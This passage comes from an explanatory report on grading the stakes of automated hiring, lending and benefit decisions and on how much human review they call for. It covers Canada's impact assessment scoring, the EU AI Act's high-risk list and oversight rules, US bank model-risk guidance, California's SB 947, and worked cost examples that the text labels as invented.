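The averages cover only the drivers who lost income. If the other third of the UK drivers saw no change, the average loss across the whole UK group would be about £3,560, and it would be smaller if some of that third gained. The data may also not represent all drivers, because people whose pay had fallen had more reason to ask for their records. Earnings could also have changed for reasons unrelated to the software, such as a change in the number of drivers on the road.

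Worker Info Exchange also cites a University of Oxford study in which 82% of UK drivers earned less per hour after dynamic pay began. Uber says the study relied on incomplete and selective data, according to GeekWeek's Polish news report *Polscy kierowcy nie wytrzymali. Tajny algorytm obniżał im pensje*.

The pay claim is still an allegation, supported by some numbers. Uber holds the data that could test it. If pay depends only on the trip, drivers who see the same trip at the same moment should get the same offer, regardless of which offers they accepted before. An independent expert could check this without publishing the formula.

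### What errors cost the employer and other people

Employers also have good reasons to worry about the opposite error, hiring or keeping the wrong person. If a home-care agency hires someone who steals, the victims are its elderly clients. A bad hire in a warehouse may leave colleagues with extra work or put them in danger. Keeping a dishonest driver exposes passengers to fraud.

Deactivating honest drivers can cost more than letting cheats keep working while their cases are reviewed. Suppose a platform's software flags 100 drivers for fraud, of whom 80 are cheating and 20 are honest. Each cheat costs passengers and the platform £200 a week. If the platform takes a week to interview all 100 before deactivating anyone, the delay costs £16,000. If it deactivates everyone at once and the honest drivers each lose £600 a week for ten weeks, they lose a total of £120,000. Even if the interviews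 cleared only half of the honest drivers, those drivers would avoid losing £60,000.

The platform might need to suspend the driver immediately if the accusation is assault rather than fraud, because another week at work could put a passenger in serious danger. It could still pay him while it investigates, so that an innocent driver doesn't lose income to keep passengers safe.

Hiring without AI also produces errors. Reading the invented employer's 1,000 CVs at two minutes each would take a recruiter more than 33 hours, and the 900th applicant might not get the same attention as the first. An AI system's false rejections count against it only to the extent that there are more of them than the employer would make anyway, or that they fall on different people.

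### When AI interviews found more workers

A field experiment in the Philippines suggests that conventional interviews miss suitable people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer-service jobs. The data covered 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). After an initial screen, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview alongside a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

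Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it 30 days later, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would produce worse results. The last two figures are shares of all applicants, so people who started work were about as likely to stay whichever interview they'd had. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* reports no significant difference in involuntary terminations between the groups. If the AI interviews had merely made unsuitable people look good, more of them should have left or been fired, so it seems likely that the human interviews had led recruiters to turn down some people who could do the job.

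Thirty days is a short time, though, and an entry-level call-centre job is easier to judge than many others. The AI only conducted the interviews, and people made every hiring decision. The results therefore support using AI to collect better information about applicants, but not letting a ranking reject 950 people whose applications nobody has read.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interview, perhaps because it was more convenient. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical glitches, which could leave an applicant without a fair hearing if nobody offered her another interview. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as the human ones, so getting the better results took up some of the time the firm saved on interviewing.

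## How are stakes graded?

A lender has to grade the stakes of a whole system, usually before using it, because it cannot study each applicant's life to decide how carefully to check its decisions. Canada's federal government grades systems by adding up points from a questionnaire, while the EU keeps a list of uses that count as high-risk. Either method can put a serious harm in a low category.

### Six factors

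Suppose a lender wrongly refuses two people the same £800 loan. One has a broken boiler in January, and the other wants new kitchen cupboards. (Both are invented, as are the figures in the other worked examples below.)

| Factor | What it measures | The boiler | The cupboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm is | No heating or hot water | Shabby cupboards |
| Duration | How long it lasts | Until she finds £800, perhaps two months | Until he saves up, perhaps a year |
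| Reversibility | How much a correction restores | The heating, but not the weeks of cold | Everything |
| Number affected | How many people suffer it | Four | One |
| Vulnerability | What makes these people easier to harm | One of the four is a baby | Nothing relevant |
| Available alternatives | What else they could do | Very little, as no other lender will accept her | Keep using the old ones |

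The harm from the cupboards lasts six times as long as the other harm but is still much smaller, because duration matters only in proportion to severity.

Vulnerability and a lack of alternatives mostly affect the stakes by changing other factors, such as how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. When a refused loan leaves a household without heat, having a baby in the home makes the cold more dangerous, and having no other lender makes it last longer. An assessor who grades the cold as severe because of the baby, and then adds points for vulnerability, has counted the baby twice. Both factors are still worth asking about, because an assessor who pictures a healthy adult with savings will grade the harm too low.

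The likelihood of an error is separate from the severity of the harm it causes. A more accurate model wrongly refuses fewer people, but each of them loses just as much. A deployer should assess likelihood and severity separately because they call for different remedies. Better data can make errors rarer, and correcting an error quickly makes it less harmful.

### Why totals mislead

Suppose a billing system overcharges 100,000 people by €20 each, while another system wrongly recommends dismissing 40 workers, who lose €50,000 each as a result. The losses total €2 million in each case.

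The overcharges are spread among 5 million bills. Checking each bill for one minute would take about 83,000 hours and, at €40 an hour, cost €3.3 million, which is more than the errors cost. The company would do better to test the system, watch for unusual charges and automatically refund everyone it overcharged. The 40 wrongful dismissals are among 2,000 recommendations. Reviewing each one for an hour would cost €80,000 and would save the workers €1 million even if it caught only half of the errors. Repaying workers afterwards would also help them less than a refund helps customers, since a worker who gets €50,000 two years later may already have lost her home.

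A total could allow for this by giving large losses extra weight. If each euro of a €50,000 loss counted ten times, the dismissals would come to €20 million. But someone has to choose the weight, and that moral judgement is easier to question when the two groups are shown separately than when it is part of a formula.

Small losses still deserve further assessment. If 1% of the people overcharged have less than €20 left until payday, 1,000 people may go overdrawn or miss a meal. If the overcharge recurs every week, it costs each person €1,040 a year. The Amsterdam court reasoned similarly about Uber's fares.

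Averages can hide serious harm too. Suppose the invented lender follows up its 600 false declines and finds that 420 people borrowed elsewhere at about the same price, 165 paid more or put off the purchase, and 15 lost a job because they had no car. The average loss would be modest, but the lender should give the most weight to the 15 people who lost jobs when it designs safeguards.

Grading every system by the worst outcome anyone can imagine would make the grades useless, because nearly every system would get the top grade. Even a missed job advert could in theory keep someone out of a career. A harm that affects 15 people out of 600, or 2.5%, is common enough to plan for. The assessor has to judge how rare a harm must be before she can ignore it, so she should write down the threshold she chose.

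### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to manage it.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
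|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The department first adds up its risk points, which gives the raw impact score. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of the 77, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the kind of decision that belongs at each one:

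| Level | Score | Impact | Usual reversibility | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible | Brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible | Short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse | Ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible | Perpetual |

The impact may be on people's rights, health, well-being or economic interests, or on an ecosystem. Higher impact levels bring stricter requirements for matters such as outside review, staff training and human involvement.

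A project with 90 raw points scores 53%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III. Departments earn these points for measures such as consulting the right people, checking data for bias, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. Many of these measures make errors rarer but no less harmful, so the deduction can lower a project's level while the loss to a wrongly refused person stays the same. The deduction depends on the department's answers in an assessment, so if the department later adopts the safeguards its level requires, the level doesn't change until it completes a new assessment.

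The questions about impact carry less than a third of the risk points. In principle, a system could score the maximum for impact and for the type of decision, score nothing elsewhere, and get 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. Another could score nothing on either and still reach 109 points, or 64%, which is Level III. Neither extreme is likely, because a project with severe effects will usually pick up points in other areas. But the score measures the risk of a whole project, so judging how badly a wrong decision could harm someone requires reading the impact answers separately.

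The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Suppose a project would score 100 points (59%, Level III) if the team knew everything about it. If the team can't answer questions worth 20 of those points, the project scores 80 (47%, Level II). A team that has never asked how long the harm lasts can get a lower grade than one that has found out. An assessor outside the Canadian government could reverse this rule and treat an unknown as serious until someone checks.

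### A published Canadian assessment

One published assessment covers a machine-learning system for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. According to the public record, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the system is meant to reduce the work of recalculating claims when someone's circumstances change or new information arrives. A recalculation can show that the original benefit was too high or too low. If it was too low, the claimant gets the difference.

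The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the system 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. On the current scale, 29 is 38% of the maximum 77 mitigation points, which is too low to reduce the risk score. The risk score of 30 is 18% of the maximum 169, which puts the system at Level I. This matches the published level, although the department may have used a version with a different maximum.

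Whether Level I is a fair grade depends on what the system's output changes. If it only sorts claims for staff to recalculate, the main risk is that nobody notices a claimant is owed money. If it can lead to an overpayment finding that nobody checks, the claimant could owe money she has already spent. Robodebt harmed people in this way, so "little to no impact" would not be an accurate description.

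In a separate set of Government of Canada results, another Employment Insurance system, meant to reduce a backlog, got Level II with only 27 points. The two assessments can't have used the same scale, because with the current bands, 30 points can be Level I only if the maximum is at least 116, while 27 points can be Level II only if the maximum is below 108.

The most likely explanation is that the questionnaire changed. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that officials had also revised the scoring. Comparing two published scores therefore requires knowing which version each department used.

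The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has also assessed Knockri, software that conducts structured interviews and scores them automatically, which it proposed to pilot in its own hiring. The Government of Canada assessment notes that the tool is not intended to replace in-person interviews later in the process. But if the score decides who reaches those interviews, a candidate who wrongly receives a low score is rejected before having one.

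### The EU's list of uses

The EU classifies a tool like Knockri by its use rather than by adding up points. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats scoring applicants' interview answers as high-risk because the use falls under Annex III of the AI Act. Annex III is an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas, so a use that isn't on it stays outside this category however much harm it does, unless the EU amends the list.

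Point 4 covers work. Its first half, 4(a), deals with recruitment and selection, including targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also reaches background checks on applicants and tools that search the internet for people who might suit a vacancy. The other half, 4(b), covers systems used to:

- make decisions about the terms of work, promotion or dismissal
- allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or personal traits
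- monitor or evaluate how people perform and behave at work.

The high-risk category covers freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. In one of the European Commission's examples, an online platform suspends a tutor for a month if her performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and closes her account if low ratings persist. This is high-risk because closing the account ends her work on the platform.

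Point 4(b) does not cover everyday management, so a system may allocate desks or set lunch times within a shift without becoming high-risk. A shift scheduler is high-risk if it takes account of punctuality and refused shifts, but generally not if it relies only on availability, a forklift permit or distance from the job. A tool that warns workers about their own mistakes without notifying anyone else is also not covered.

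Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. The European Commission limits it to access to essential services, which include housing, electricity, phone contracts, bank accounts, ordinary loans, mortgages and higher card limits. Its draft puts several financial uses outside:

- **Stand-alone pricing.** A separate system that sets the interest rate is outside, even if it uses a credit score. A single system that both assesses the borrower and sets the rate is high-risk.
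- **Fraud detection.** This is outside if finding fraud is the system's main purpose, even if the result feeds into a credit assessment.
- **Premium credit cards and special loans, such as those for leisure or travel.** The provider must be able to show that the system is solely for non-essential services. If it is also for ordinary loans, it is high-risk.
- **Valuing collateral.** A system that values only the asset behind a loan is outside.

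A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if its task is narrow or preparatory and it doesn't profile people.

These rules will now start on the postponed date of 2 December 2027 whether or not the technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament research service found in October that only one of the standards had been published. A high-risk system put on the market before the start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A CV ranker that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

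### Testing the list against the person's loss

A list of uses works only as well as it matches what people stand to lose. The match is often poor at the edges:

| Wrong output | High-risk in the EU draft? | What the person might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan refused | Yes | A boiler repair, or a little extra interest elsewhere |
| Loan to attend a funeral abroad refused | No, if the system handles only travel loans | The funeral |
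| Interest rate set at 14% instead of 9% | No, if a separate system sets it | About £940 on an £8,000 loan over four years |
| House valued too low | No, if the system values only the house | The mortgage, and then the house |
| Honest customer flagged for fraud | No | Access to wages, and the means to pay rent |
| Worker given a low rating that nobody acts on | Yes | Very little |
| Worker offered fewer deliveries because of where she lives | Generally no | Part of her income |

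The exemption for fraud detection is the most serious mismatch between the high-risk category and the stakes. Someone wrongly refused a €500 loan might pay €60 more to borrow from another lender, which is far less than she could lose if a fraud detection system wrongly froze her salary. Two systems that assess the same loan application can also be classified differently. A credit model that rates the applicant is high-risk, but a document checker that looks for forged payslips is exempt, even though an applicant whose payslip is wrongly judged a forgery would lose the same loan and might also have to explain an accusation of fraud.

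Banks have reasons to want lighter rules here. They may have only seconds to stop a suspicious payment, and victims of real fraud lose money too. These are good reasons to let a bank pause a payment before anyone reviews it, but they don't change how much an honest customer loses if the pause lasts three weeks.

Point 5(a) of the list covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. A tool that wrongly reclaims benefits from a claimant can therefore be high-risk, while one that wrongly freezes her bank account is not.

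The EU's method still has advantages over Canada's. A provider can't get a CV ranker into a lower category by giving hopeful answers to a questionnaire, and a buyer can tell quickly that the rules apply. But Canada's scoring can identify a serious harm in a use nobody thought to list, and its four levels distinguish between systems the EU puts in the same category. In the EU, a system that ranks applicants for weekend café jobs and one that dismisses care workers are both high-risk, even if a dismissed worker could lose her visa.

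A deployer could use the EU list as a minimum. A system needs a proper assessment if its use is on the list, but the deployer still has to ask how a wrong output would harm someone when the use is not listed.

### Article 27 and ISO/IEC 42005

Article 27 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if that harm occurs. They must then notify the market surveillance authority.

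The invented lender would have to do this, but the invented employer would not, because Article 27 does not cover ordinary private employers. The employer's CV ranker would still be high-risk, and the ranker's provider would have its own duties, but only the employer knows which of its vacancies include visa sponsorship or housing.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, offers voluntary guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. It covers when to do an assessment, whom to consider and what to record. It has no points system like Canada's or list like the EU's, so an employer that follows it must still decide how serious each harm is.

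### What a bank's own grading measures

Banks already grade their models, but mainly by how an error would affect the bank. On 17 April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the same guidance in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

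The agencies tailor the guidance to a bank's size, complexity and exposure to model risk, and expect it to be most useful for models that support significant parts of the bank's business. It matters mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following it.

The invented lender shows that this approach can miss applicants' losses, which don't appear in the lender's accounts. Its 350 false approvals cost it £3,000 each, or £1.05 million in all. Its 600 false declines cost it £300 each, or £180,000. By that measure, false approvals are nearly six times as important. But if 15 of the 600 people wrongly declined lost their jobs and went six months without a £2,000 monthly wage, they would lose £180,000, as much as the lender loses on all 600.

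The OCC bulletin confirms that the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. These exclusions make some sense for managing statistical models, but they don't reflect how much harm a system can do. If a bank replaced its credit model with a generative one, the guidance would no longer cover the system, but applicants would have just as much to lose. Robodebt's harm came largely from division, which is the kind of simple arithmetic the guidance excludes.

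The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance at banks. The agencies have promised to ask for views on banks' use of AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

### When to grade a system again

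Canadian departments complete their assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. After that, they must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent updates for systems that are rated Level III or IV, affect many people, or operate in an environment that changes quickly.

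Some of the most important changes leave the model exactly as it was. A deployer should reassess the stakes when:

- **The output has a new consequence.** A fraud flag that used to send a file to a caseworker now stops the payment. The flag is no more likely to be wrong than before, but each error does far more damage.
- **The system reaches new people.** An employer that used a ranking for graduate posts starts using it for jobs that come with a visa. Michigan's agency did something similar when it ran its fraud system on six years of old claims.
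- **People have fewer alternatives.** Other lenders adopt the same score, so an applicant whom one of them refuses can no longer go to the next.
- **Mistakes become more expensive.** A lender introduces late fees, so a loan that a customer can't repay does more harm than before.
- **Someone suffers a harm that the assessment called unlikely.** One case may be enough to show that the original grade was wrong.

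A change can also lower the stakes. If a bank starts letting customers withdraw money for rent and food from a frozen account, a false fraud flag does them less harm, and the bank can take that into account. It should first check that customers know about the arrangement and can get the money the same day.

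## How much human review do given stakes call for?

High stakes are a reason to consider human review, but they don't show that it will help. Reviewers take time, miss some errors and overturn some decisions that were right. Review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes plus the cost of doing it.

### When review pays for itself

The computer scientist C. K. Chow studied a simple form of this problem in 1970, working out when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should pass a case on instead of deciding it. Researchers call this the reject option. In the simplest version, the machine should pass a case on if the chance that its answer is wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of passing it on. If a wrongly refused loan does €2,400 of harm and an underwriter's review costs €30, the lender should review any refusal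 with more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong.

That threshold is too low in practice because it assumes that the underwriter is always right. A more realistic rule counts both mistakes a reviewer can make and gives each its own cost, an approach known as cost-sensitive decision-making. Review then pays when:

*qdH* − (1 − *q*)*fC* > *r*

| Symbol | Meaning | The lender's declines |
|---|---|---|
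| *q* | Chance that the AI output is wrong | 20% |
| *d* | Detection rate | 50% |
| *H* | Harm that a correction avoids | €2,400 |
| *f* | Wrongful override rate | 5% |
| *C* | Cost of a wrongful override | €4,000 |
| *r* | Cost of reviewing one case | €30 |

The first part, *qdH*, is the harm that reviewers prevent in an average case. The second, (1 − *q*)*fC*, is the harm they cause by overturning correct outputs.

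The 20% comes from the invented lender's 600 false declines out of 3,000. The other figures are new and, like those in the rest of the worked examples, invented. The €2,400 consists of the applicant's €2,000 loss and the lender's €400 in lost income. The lender loses the €4,000 when its underwriters approve someone who then defaults.

If underwriters review all 3,000 declines, they correct 300 false ones, which avoids €720,000 of harm. They also approve 120 people who default, which costs €480,000, and the underwriters' time costs €90,000. The net gain is €150,000, or €50 a case.

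This gain is easy to lose:

| Change to the example | Gain or loss per case |
|---|---|
| None | +€50 |
| A borrower who defaults also loses €1,000 | +€10 |
| Underwriters detect 30% of false declines instead of 50% | −€46 |
| They wrongly override 10% of correct declines instead of 5% | −€110 |
| The lender counts only its own €400 | −€150 |

Review does as much harm as good if underwriters detect only about 40% of the errors, or if they still detect half but their wrongful override rate rises to about 6.6%. A deployer that has measured neither rate doesn't know whether its reviewers are doing more good than harm.

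A lender might not pay for this review voluntarily because, as the last row shows, the lender loses €450,000 while applicants gain €600,000. The formula doesn't determine whether the lender should bear that cost, so someone has to decide.

### Choosing cases

The lender does not have to review every decline. With the same figures, reviewing a single case pays if the chance that the decline is wrong is above about 16%:

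*q* > (*r* + *fC*) / (*dH* + *fC*) = 230 / 1,400

Most of that threshold comes from wrongful overrides rather than the underwriters' pay. It would still be 14% if their time cost nothing, but only 2.5% if they never overturned a correct decline. A lender that wants to review more cases should therefore find out why its underwriters approve people who default before it looks for cheaper underwriters.

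The two groups of applicants from the earlier example fall on either side of the threshold. About 16% of Group A's 2,100 declines are wrong, and reviewing them loses €10 a case. In Group B, 30% of the 900 declines are wrong, and reviewing them gains €190 a case. Reviewing only Group B's declines would gain €171,000, more than reviewing all 3,000 would, with less than a third of the work. The lender would still need a lawful way to pick those cases.

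When more is at stake, a smaller chance of error justifies review. Suppose a wrongful dismissal does €50,000 of harm, keeping someone the employer should have dismissed costs €20,000, and a review costs €100. With the same detection and override rates, the threshold for review falls to about 4%.

Even so, review can cost more than it saves when stakes are high. In an earlier example, 40 of 2,000 recommendations were wrongful dismissals. Reviewers who caught half of them would save the workers €1 million, but that sum left out wrongful overrides. If the reviewers also overrode 5% of the justified dismissals, the employer would keep 98 people it had good reason to dismiss, at a cost of €1.96 million. The review would pay only if the wrongful override rate were below about 2%.

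The employer could ask a second person to check each proposed override. This would take little work, since there would be only 118 of them. But the second check would reverse some of the 20 right overrides as well as some of the wrong ones, and the employer would need to track both.

### Confidence scores

Choosing cases this way requires an estimate of how likely each output is to be wrong. Some systems provide this estimate as a confidence score. Guidance from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, suggests showing the score to human reviewers so they know to have more input in the final decision when it is relatively low.

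This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that outputs given a 20% chance of error are wrong about 20% of the time. Suppose a lender's system gives a 10% chance of error to declines that are wrong 20% of the time. The lender would not review them, because 10% is below its 16% threshold, and would lose the €50 gain from reviewing each one. The low scores would also give reviewers a reason to relax in cases where they should be suspicious.

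An error score can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. If the lender's system gave every decline a 20% chance of error, it would be well calibrated across all 3,000 declines but would overstate the chance of error in Group A and understate it in Group B. The lender would need a separate error estimate for each group to discover this.

### Learning to defer

A confidence score measures how likely the AI is to be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. A method called learning to defer trains the system to account for the reviewer's strengths when selecting which cases to refer to them.

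Consider two kinds of decline:

| | Very short credit file | Conflicting records of income |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decline is wrong | 20% | 12% |
| Detection rate | 25% | 80% |
| Wrongful override rate | 5% | 2% |
| Gain or loss per review | −€70 | +€130 |

A lender should have underwriters review files with conflicting records rather than short files. An underwriter can resolve a conflict over income by phoning the employer, but a nearly empty file gives her no more information than the model had. A lender that used only the 16% threshold would review the short files and ignore the conflicting records.

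The short files might still be worth reviewing if the underwriter had more information. If asking for a year of rent payments raised her detection rate to 60% and the cost of a review to €50, each review would gain €78 instead of losing €70.

Training a system to defer to a reviewer requires many past cases in which the lender knows both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. The lender usually doesn't know the right answer for loans that were refused. The training can also go out of date when staff leave, because the system may keep sending a new underwriter the cases that suited the old one.

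### When reviewers run out of time

When there are more cases than reviewers can handle, reviewing fewer of them properly is usually better than rushing through them all. Suppose the lender can pay for only half the hours it needs. If underwriters spend half the time on each of the 3,000 declines, the cost falls to €15 a case. Suppose their detection rate also drops to 30%. Each review then loses €31, leaving the lender and its applicants €93,000 worse off than with no review. If the underwriters instead spend the full time on each of 1,500 randomly chosen declines, the gain is €75,000.

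Lenders can do better still by prioritizing the cases with the highest gain per hour of review. A review that gains €40 in ten minutes is a better use of an underwriter's time than one that gains €50 in half an hour. But a lender that always followed this rule might never review complicated cases, so it should reserve some time for them.

### Where reviewers look

A skilled reviewer can't correct errors in cases she never sees. Suppose 40 of the invented employer's 1,000 applicants are well qualified. The ranking puts 28 of them in the top 50 and leaves 12 among the 950 whose applications nobody reads. The recruiter will recover none of those 12, however carefully she reviews the top 50.

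If she also reads a random 10% of the rest, or 95 CVs, she can expect to find about one of the 12, with a 28% chance of finding none. Reading the 95 CVs at two minutes each takes a little over three hours.

The sample is more useful for measuring the problem than for fixing it. Over ten similar hiring rounds, she would read 950 of these CVs and find about 12 well-qualified people. The employer would learn that its ranking misses roughly that many in each round, and could then adjust the ranking or read more applications.

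To recover more people, the recruiter could read the CVs just below the cut-off. If six of the 12 rank between 51st and 150th, she could find up to six in about the time the random sample takes. But she would miss a good applicant whom the software had put near the bottom, perhaps because it misread the layout of the CV. She could catch both kinds of mistake by reading some CVs from just below the cut-off and a few at random from further down.

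Reading all 950 would take nearly 32 hours and, at €40 an hour, cost about €1,270, or just over €100 for each of the 12 well-qualified applicants among them. An employer filling ten permanent posts may find this cheap. More reading can lead to better hires and give qualified people a fairer chance, but it can't reduce the number of rejections, because there are still only ten jobs.

A review is also worth less the later it happens. In the formula, *H* is the harm that a correction can still prevent, so it shrinks while a customer waits for her bank to check a frozen account.

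### Canada's requirements by level

Regulators generally want human oversight to increase with risk. In a checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. Canada's directive on automated decisions more specifically ties human involvement to a system's impact level.

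Appendix C of the directive sets out the requirements for each level. In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat drew the main line between Levels II and III. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping that line but giving people more to do on both sides of it:

| | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|
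| 2023 text | The system may decide without direct human involvement | People must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |
| 2024 proposal | The system may still decide, but people check its quality and can override it | A person still makes the final decision, and people review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness |

Other requirements increase with the level. Under the 2023 text, staff had to complete training courses for systems at Level III and above, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The 2024 proposal would have extended the training requirement to every level. It would also have required departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to find problems. These records would help a department estimate its error rates.

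The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring. A department should check the current wording before relying on either earlier text.

A small difference in scoring can matter a great deal at the line between Levels II and III. In the earlier example, a single mitigation point moved a project from Level III, where a person must make every final decision, to Level II, where the system can make them all.

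Two real systems were rated at levels that call for less human review. The Employment Insurance tool discussed earlier was at Level I, so the Government of Canada listed no requirement for direct human involvement. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* put an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of federal pay cases at Level II during the assistant's design. A department can still add a human check at either level, and it should consider one wherever an error could leave somebody without money for rent.

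### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

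None of this specifies how many cases people must review. A lender could give its underwriters a well-designed screen and full power to override, and still have them look at only a few declines. Article 14 is much more exact about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, it requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU evidently could have specified how much review a loan or dismissal needs, but chose to leave that to providers and deployers.

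Some researchers want stricter legal requirements for reviewers. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should set criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. Deployers can test competence and knowledge, but moral character is harder to assess fairly. They would learn more by giving reviewers past decisions, some of them known to be wrong, and recording how many errors the reviewers correct.

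In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) says that determining whether supervision is possible and effective requires evaluating the system, the processing and its context, not just the individual reviewer. For example, the same underwriter might catch most errors when reviewing twenty files a day but almost none when reviewing two hundred.

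### California's law on AI-only firing

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.

If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must get written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision. She can also ask for a description of her data that the system used.

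The law is narrower than the bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected contractors as well as employees. The new law would not help the hypothetical employer's 950 applicants.

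Its main weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that produced it, rather than with witness interviews, personnel files or the employee's work. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner shows long periods of inactivity. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same gaps and could treat them as corroboration. If the reviewer talks to the worker, she may learn that the scanner was broken. Rechecking the data can catch a mistake in the system's analysis, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake in the data itself.

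According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an earlier version of the law would have required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. That version applied even when a system's output only assisted the decision, while the final law requires corroboration only when an employer relies primarily on the output. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over the word "primarily" because the law does not define it.

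The law does make it harder for employers to exploit the uncertainty. In a case about the review duties, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. The clause on what that person must show refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits termination, although the part of the same sentence on what the employer must prove includes it. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed deactivation from the bill's summary, so they may have overlooked this mention of it. An employer could still argue that the burden does not shift when it fires somebody.

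The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $100, an employer considering only that penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected to be caught more than one time in five. Courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which makes skipping reviews much riskier. A union can agree to waive the law if its contract protects workers from algorithmic management.

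### Conditions set by AI developers

Companies that build general-purpose AI models also restrict how customers use them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment and credit. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treated assessing creditworthiness, approving loans and screening CVs as high-risk uses, and required a qualified professional to review the outputs before they became final.

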